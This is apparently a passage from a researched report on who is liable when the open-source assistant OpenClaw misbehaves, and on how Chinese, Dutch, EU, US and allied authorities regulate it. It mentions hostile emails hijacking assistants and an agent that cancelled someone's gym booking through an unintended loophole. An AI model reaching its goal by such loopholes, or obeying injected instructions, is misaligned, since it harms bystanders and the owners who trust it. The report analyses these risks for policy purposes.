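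The owner will probably have to pay for the ticket. Nearly every American state has a law under which a person's software can make a binding contract that nobody reviewed, and the airline received a valid order from the right account. Shoppers in the EU can return most online purchases within 14 days, which would help an owner whose assistant bought the wrong product, but the rule doesn't cover flights.

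Liability is less clear if an attacker hijacked the assistant and chose the purchase. American payment rules limit a customer's losses when another person makes an unauthorised transfer, but usually not when the customer gave that person the means to pay. Regulators wrote those rules with people in mind, and the rules don't fit a hijacked assistant well because the owner gave it the card but a stranger decided what to buy.

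The friend is in a worse position than the owner because the friend agreed to none of this. EU data-protection law exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the friend may have no claim under it against the owner. The exemption doesn't cover the companies involved or a freelancer who connects an assistant to clients' mail. The law firm Simmons & Simmons points out in *Moltbook & OpenClaw* that OpenClaw handles content locally but calls outside models and connected services. Several companies may therefore have received the medical details before the attacker did.

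It may also be hard to establish what went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, warns that scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make responsibility hard to assign. In this example, the host has the server's records, the model company has the text it processed, and the owner has a transcript that the hijacked assistant may have been able to edit.

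### China restricts OpenClaw and subsidises it

On 10 March 2026, China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). By then, all the major Chinese cloud platforms were offering one-click installation. CNCERT also said that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

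Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw around the same time. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, some notices banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required approval in advance. Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. One person told Bloomberg that a ban also covered the families of military personnel.

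Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the two government bodies it contacted didn't immediately reply, so the exact reach of the restrictions is uncertain. This evidence doesn't fully support headlines saying OpenClaw is banned from government computers. Other authorities acted publicly. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance.

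Three days after CNCERT's alert, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), the centre said default settings let any outside address connect and remote access needed no login. That description is too sweeping, because Censys found in January that most exposed control pages required a token.

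On 22 March, CNCERT and a cybersecurity association published guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advise individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container, and never to run it with administrator rights. This advice is sound and stricter than OpenClaw's defaults. The guidelines also tell individuals not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw, which would rule out connecting most people's mailboxes.

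Under the guidelines, cloud providers should assess the security of what they offer and better protect their servers. A provider can make these improvements once for thousands of customers, many of whom chose one-click installation because they couldn't do the work themselves.

Meanwhile, local government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered startups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on OpenClaw, and Tencent and JD.com were releasing OpenClaw apps. These policies don't necessarily conflict, since a country can keep a tool out of its banks and still want an industry around it. But a subsidised startup competing for customers has an incentive to make installation quick, and isolating the assistant properly slows installation down.

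Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued a separate alert on 16 March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued alert cautioning security risks*, the commissioner advised people to grant agents the minimum access, download them only from official channels and be careful with plugins. The commissioner also recommended involving a person when an AI decision could significantly affect someone.

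### Advice from other governments

The Dutch data-protection authority warned against OpenClaw a month before CNCERT did. On 12 February, it cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*.

Six days earlier, a member of the Dutch parliament had asked the government whether AI systems should be able to buy things and enter into contracts on their own. State Secretary Aerdts answered for the government in April that this depends on the use, and that it must be clear who is responsible for what the system does on a user's behalf (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts also listed confusion about responsibility among the risks of such assistants, but proposed no rule for resolving it. Aerdts urged people to be very restrained in using OpenClaw for the time being and to keep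 it off systems with private or confidential data.

Aerdts also explained how the EU's AI Act applies. If an assistant can send emails or post online by itself, its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. This could matter a great deal to the people an assistant writes to, because its messages often come from the owner's account and look as if the owner wrote them. The strictest rules cover only listed high-risk uses, such as grading pupils, so they don't apply to moving a dentist appointment.

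In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance advising organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and organisations to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

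The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and a household has no security department to carry out most of its steps. But in August, Australia's cyber agency issued a reminder about the guidance in response to a case involving one person's assistant, after the ABC reported on the gym waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The agency treated the cancelled reservation as an example of an agent reaching its goal through a loophole the user didn't intend it to use.

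Public bodies have received more specific advice on responsibility. According to the law firm Freshfields, non-binding guidance from New South Wales in October 2025 calls for a named person to be accountable for each agent, with defined limits on the agent's authority. In a household, that person would be the agent's owner, who may not know what limits to set.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on common standards. In January 2026, it published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking the public for information on securing AI agents, including against hijacking. A month later, it announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme of voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. NIST also plans security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. These would be useful because companies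 now mostly test their own products.

NIST staff have since started a series on agent identity, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Identity matters for responsibility because a shop that could tell an assistant from its owner could set different limits for each. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. None of this work requires developers to change anything.

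### EU law and free software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software, including software that runs in the cloud. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the published text.

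Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December. In September, only three had finished and twelve more had draft laws, according to the lawyer Baird (2026). If a country misses the deadline, consumers there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a company.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The OpenClaw Foundation is a non-profit that gives its software away, so the exclusion probably covers it, although no court has yet had the chance to decide such a case.

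The exclusion doesn't cover a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product. If the OpenClaw code is defective, the company can be liable even though the volunteers who wrote it are not. The company can't escape this liability by writing "as is" in its terms.

A product can be commercial even if users pay nothing. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as a commercial activity. Muse may well qualify, since Meta trains its models on users' conversations unless they opt out.

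However, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Financial losses and privacy breaches don't qualify on their own. The owner in the earlier example therefore couldn't use the directive to claim for the price of the ticket or the leaked letters, even if a company had sold them the assistant. Someone whose packaged assistant erased the only copies of their family photos would have a much better case.

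Courts will also have to decide whether an assistant is defective because a hostile email can hijack it. The legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect. Even if nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, as a seller might argue, a customer might reasonably expect an assistant to ask before it deletes a photo collection. The directive makes such claims easier to prove by giving claimants more access to a company's evidence and letting courts presume a defect in some cases.

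Products already on sale mostly stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Because OpenClaw changes so often, many packaged versions could soon come under them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that apply before anyone suffers harm. Since 11 September 2026, makers of commercial products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other requirements start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings, provide security updates and check the free components they include. An assistant that runs purely as a cloud service may fall outside the act.

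The act also excludes non-commercial free software, but it places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation could be one. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, who cannot fine it for breaking these rules. From the end of 2027, a company selling an OpenClaw product in the EU may therefore have to ship stricter defaults than the foundation does.

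### Employers, and Microsoft's change of course

Employers can restrict these assistants without waiting for any of these laws. The restrictions at Chinese state banks worked partly as workplace rules about what staff could install. They protect the bank's records but not employees' private mailboxes at home. A ban can also be hard to enforce when staff can use a phone to text an assistant running on their own server, which may be why some of the notices covered phones on the company's network.

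Microsoft went from warning about OpenClaw to building on it within a few months. In February 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to that of a virus. By May, Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, and in June it announced Scout. OpenClaw later announced that another product, Microsoft Autopilot, is built on OpenClaw, and that Microsoft's developers were contributing native Windows support and helping to make assistants follow set policies.

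Scout addresses part of the original worry by giving employers more control over each agent, which may help explain the apparent reversal. Commercial interest is another plausible reason, since customers wanted such assistants and rivals were already selling them. Neither explanation is evidence that OpenClaw had become safe enough for Nadella's warning to no longer apply to a copy someone installs at home.

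### Should the defaults protect beginners?

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without asking, and people disagree about who is responsible for the consequences. Some want maintainers to ship restrictive settings that experts can loosen. Others argue that people who choose a powerful open tool after reading its warnings accept the risks.

One argument for leaving the defaults alone is that the maintainers owe little to people who choose to install the code, since they give it away, publish its weaknesses and document how to make it more secure. If volunteers had to answer for every stranger's use of their work, some would stop publishing, and owners would have fewer alternatives to assistants that large companies control. Experienced owners may also have good reasons to let an assistant run commands freely, for example when it runs on a spare computer with nothing valuable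 on it.

Restrictive defaults can also fail. Studies by Anthropic and by Zhong and colleagues suggest that owners may approve requests without reading them or turn the protection off. A default that asks about everything could therefore annoy owners without protecting them much, while letting maintainers blame whoever clicked "allow".

The argument for stricter defaults is that many owners never actually chose the risks they are supposed to have accepted. Someone who doesn't know what a shell is can't weigh the risk of giving an assistant access to one. A programmer can change a setting in a minute, so it seems better for the default to suit people who don't know how to change it. The cybersecurity agencies' guidance also favours safe defaults, though the agencies were writing about organisations.

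OpenClaw's intended audience has changed as well. When one of its maintainers warned off people who couldn't use a command line, it was fairly reasonable to expect owners to look after themselves. The project now has a simple installer, paid staff and, in its own words, "a mission to bring personal AI to everyone", so it can't easily go on relying on a warning meant to keep beginners out.

An owner can also accept risks only for themselves. Neither the person at the top of the gym's waiting list nor Scott Shambaugh had chosen OpenClaw. This weakens the case for leaving everything to the owner, particularly for actions such as publishing a post, cancelling a booking or writing to someone new.

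The maintainers could give the two groups of users different default settings. The simple installer could turn on a sandbox and require approval for purchases and messages to new people, while the command-line installation kept its present settings. Requiring approval for only a few consequential actions would avoid most of the fatigue of approving every command. The maintainers already have many of the parts, but they would have to extend approvals to the built-in messaging tool.

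Stricter defaults wouldn't make the maintainers responsible for everything that happens afterwards. An owner who deliberately turns them off has made a real choice, and a company that removes them to sell a product that is easier to use has made that choice for its customers. Even with stricter defaults, a hostile email could get through, and the friend whose medical details leaked would still have to work out whom to ask for compensation.
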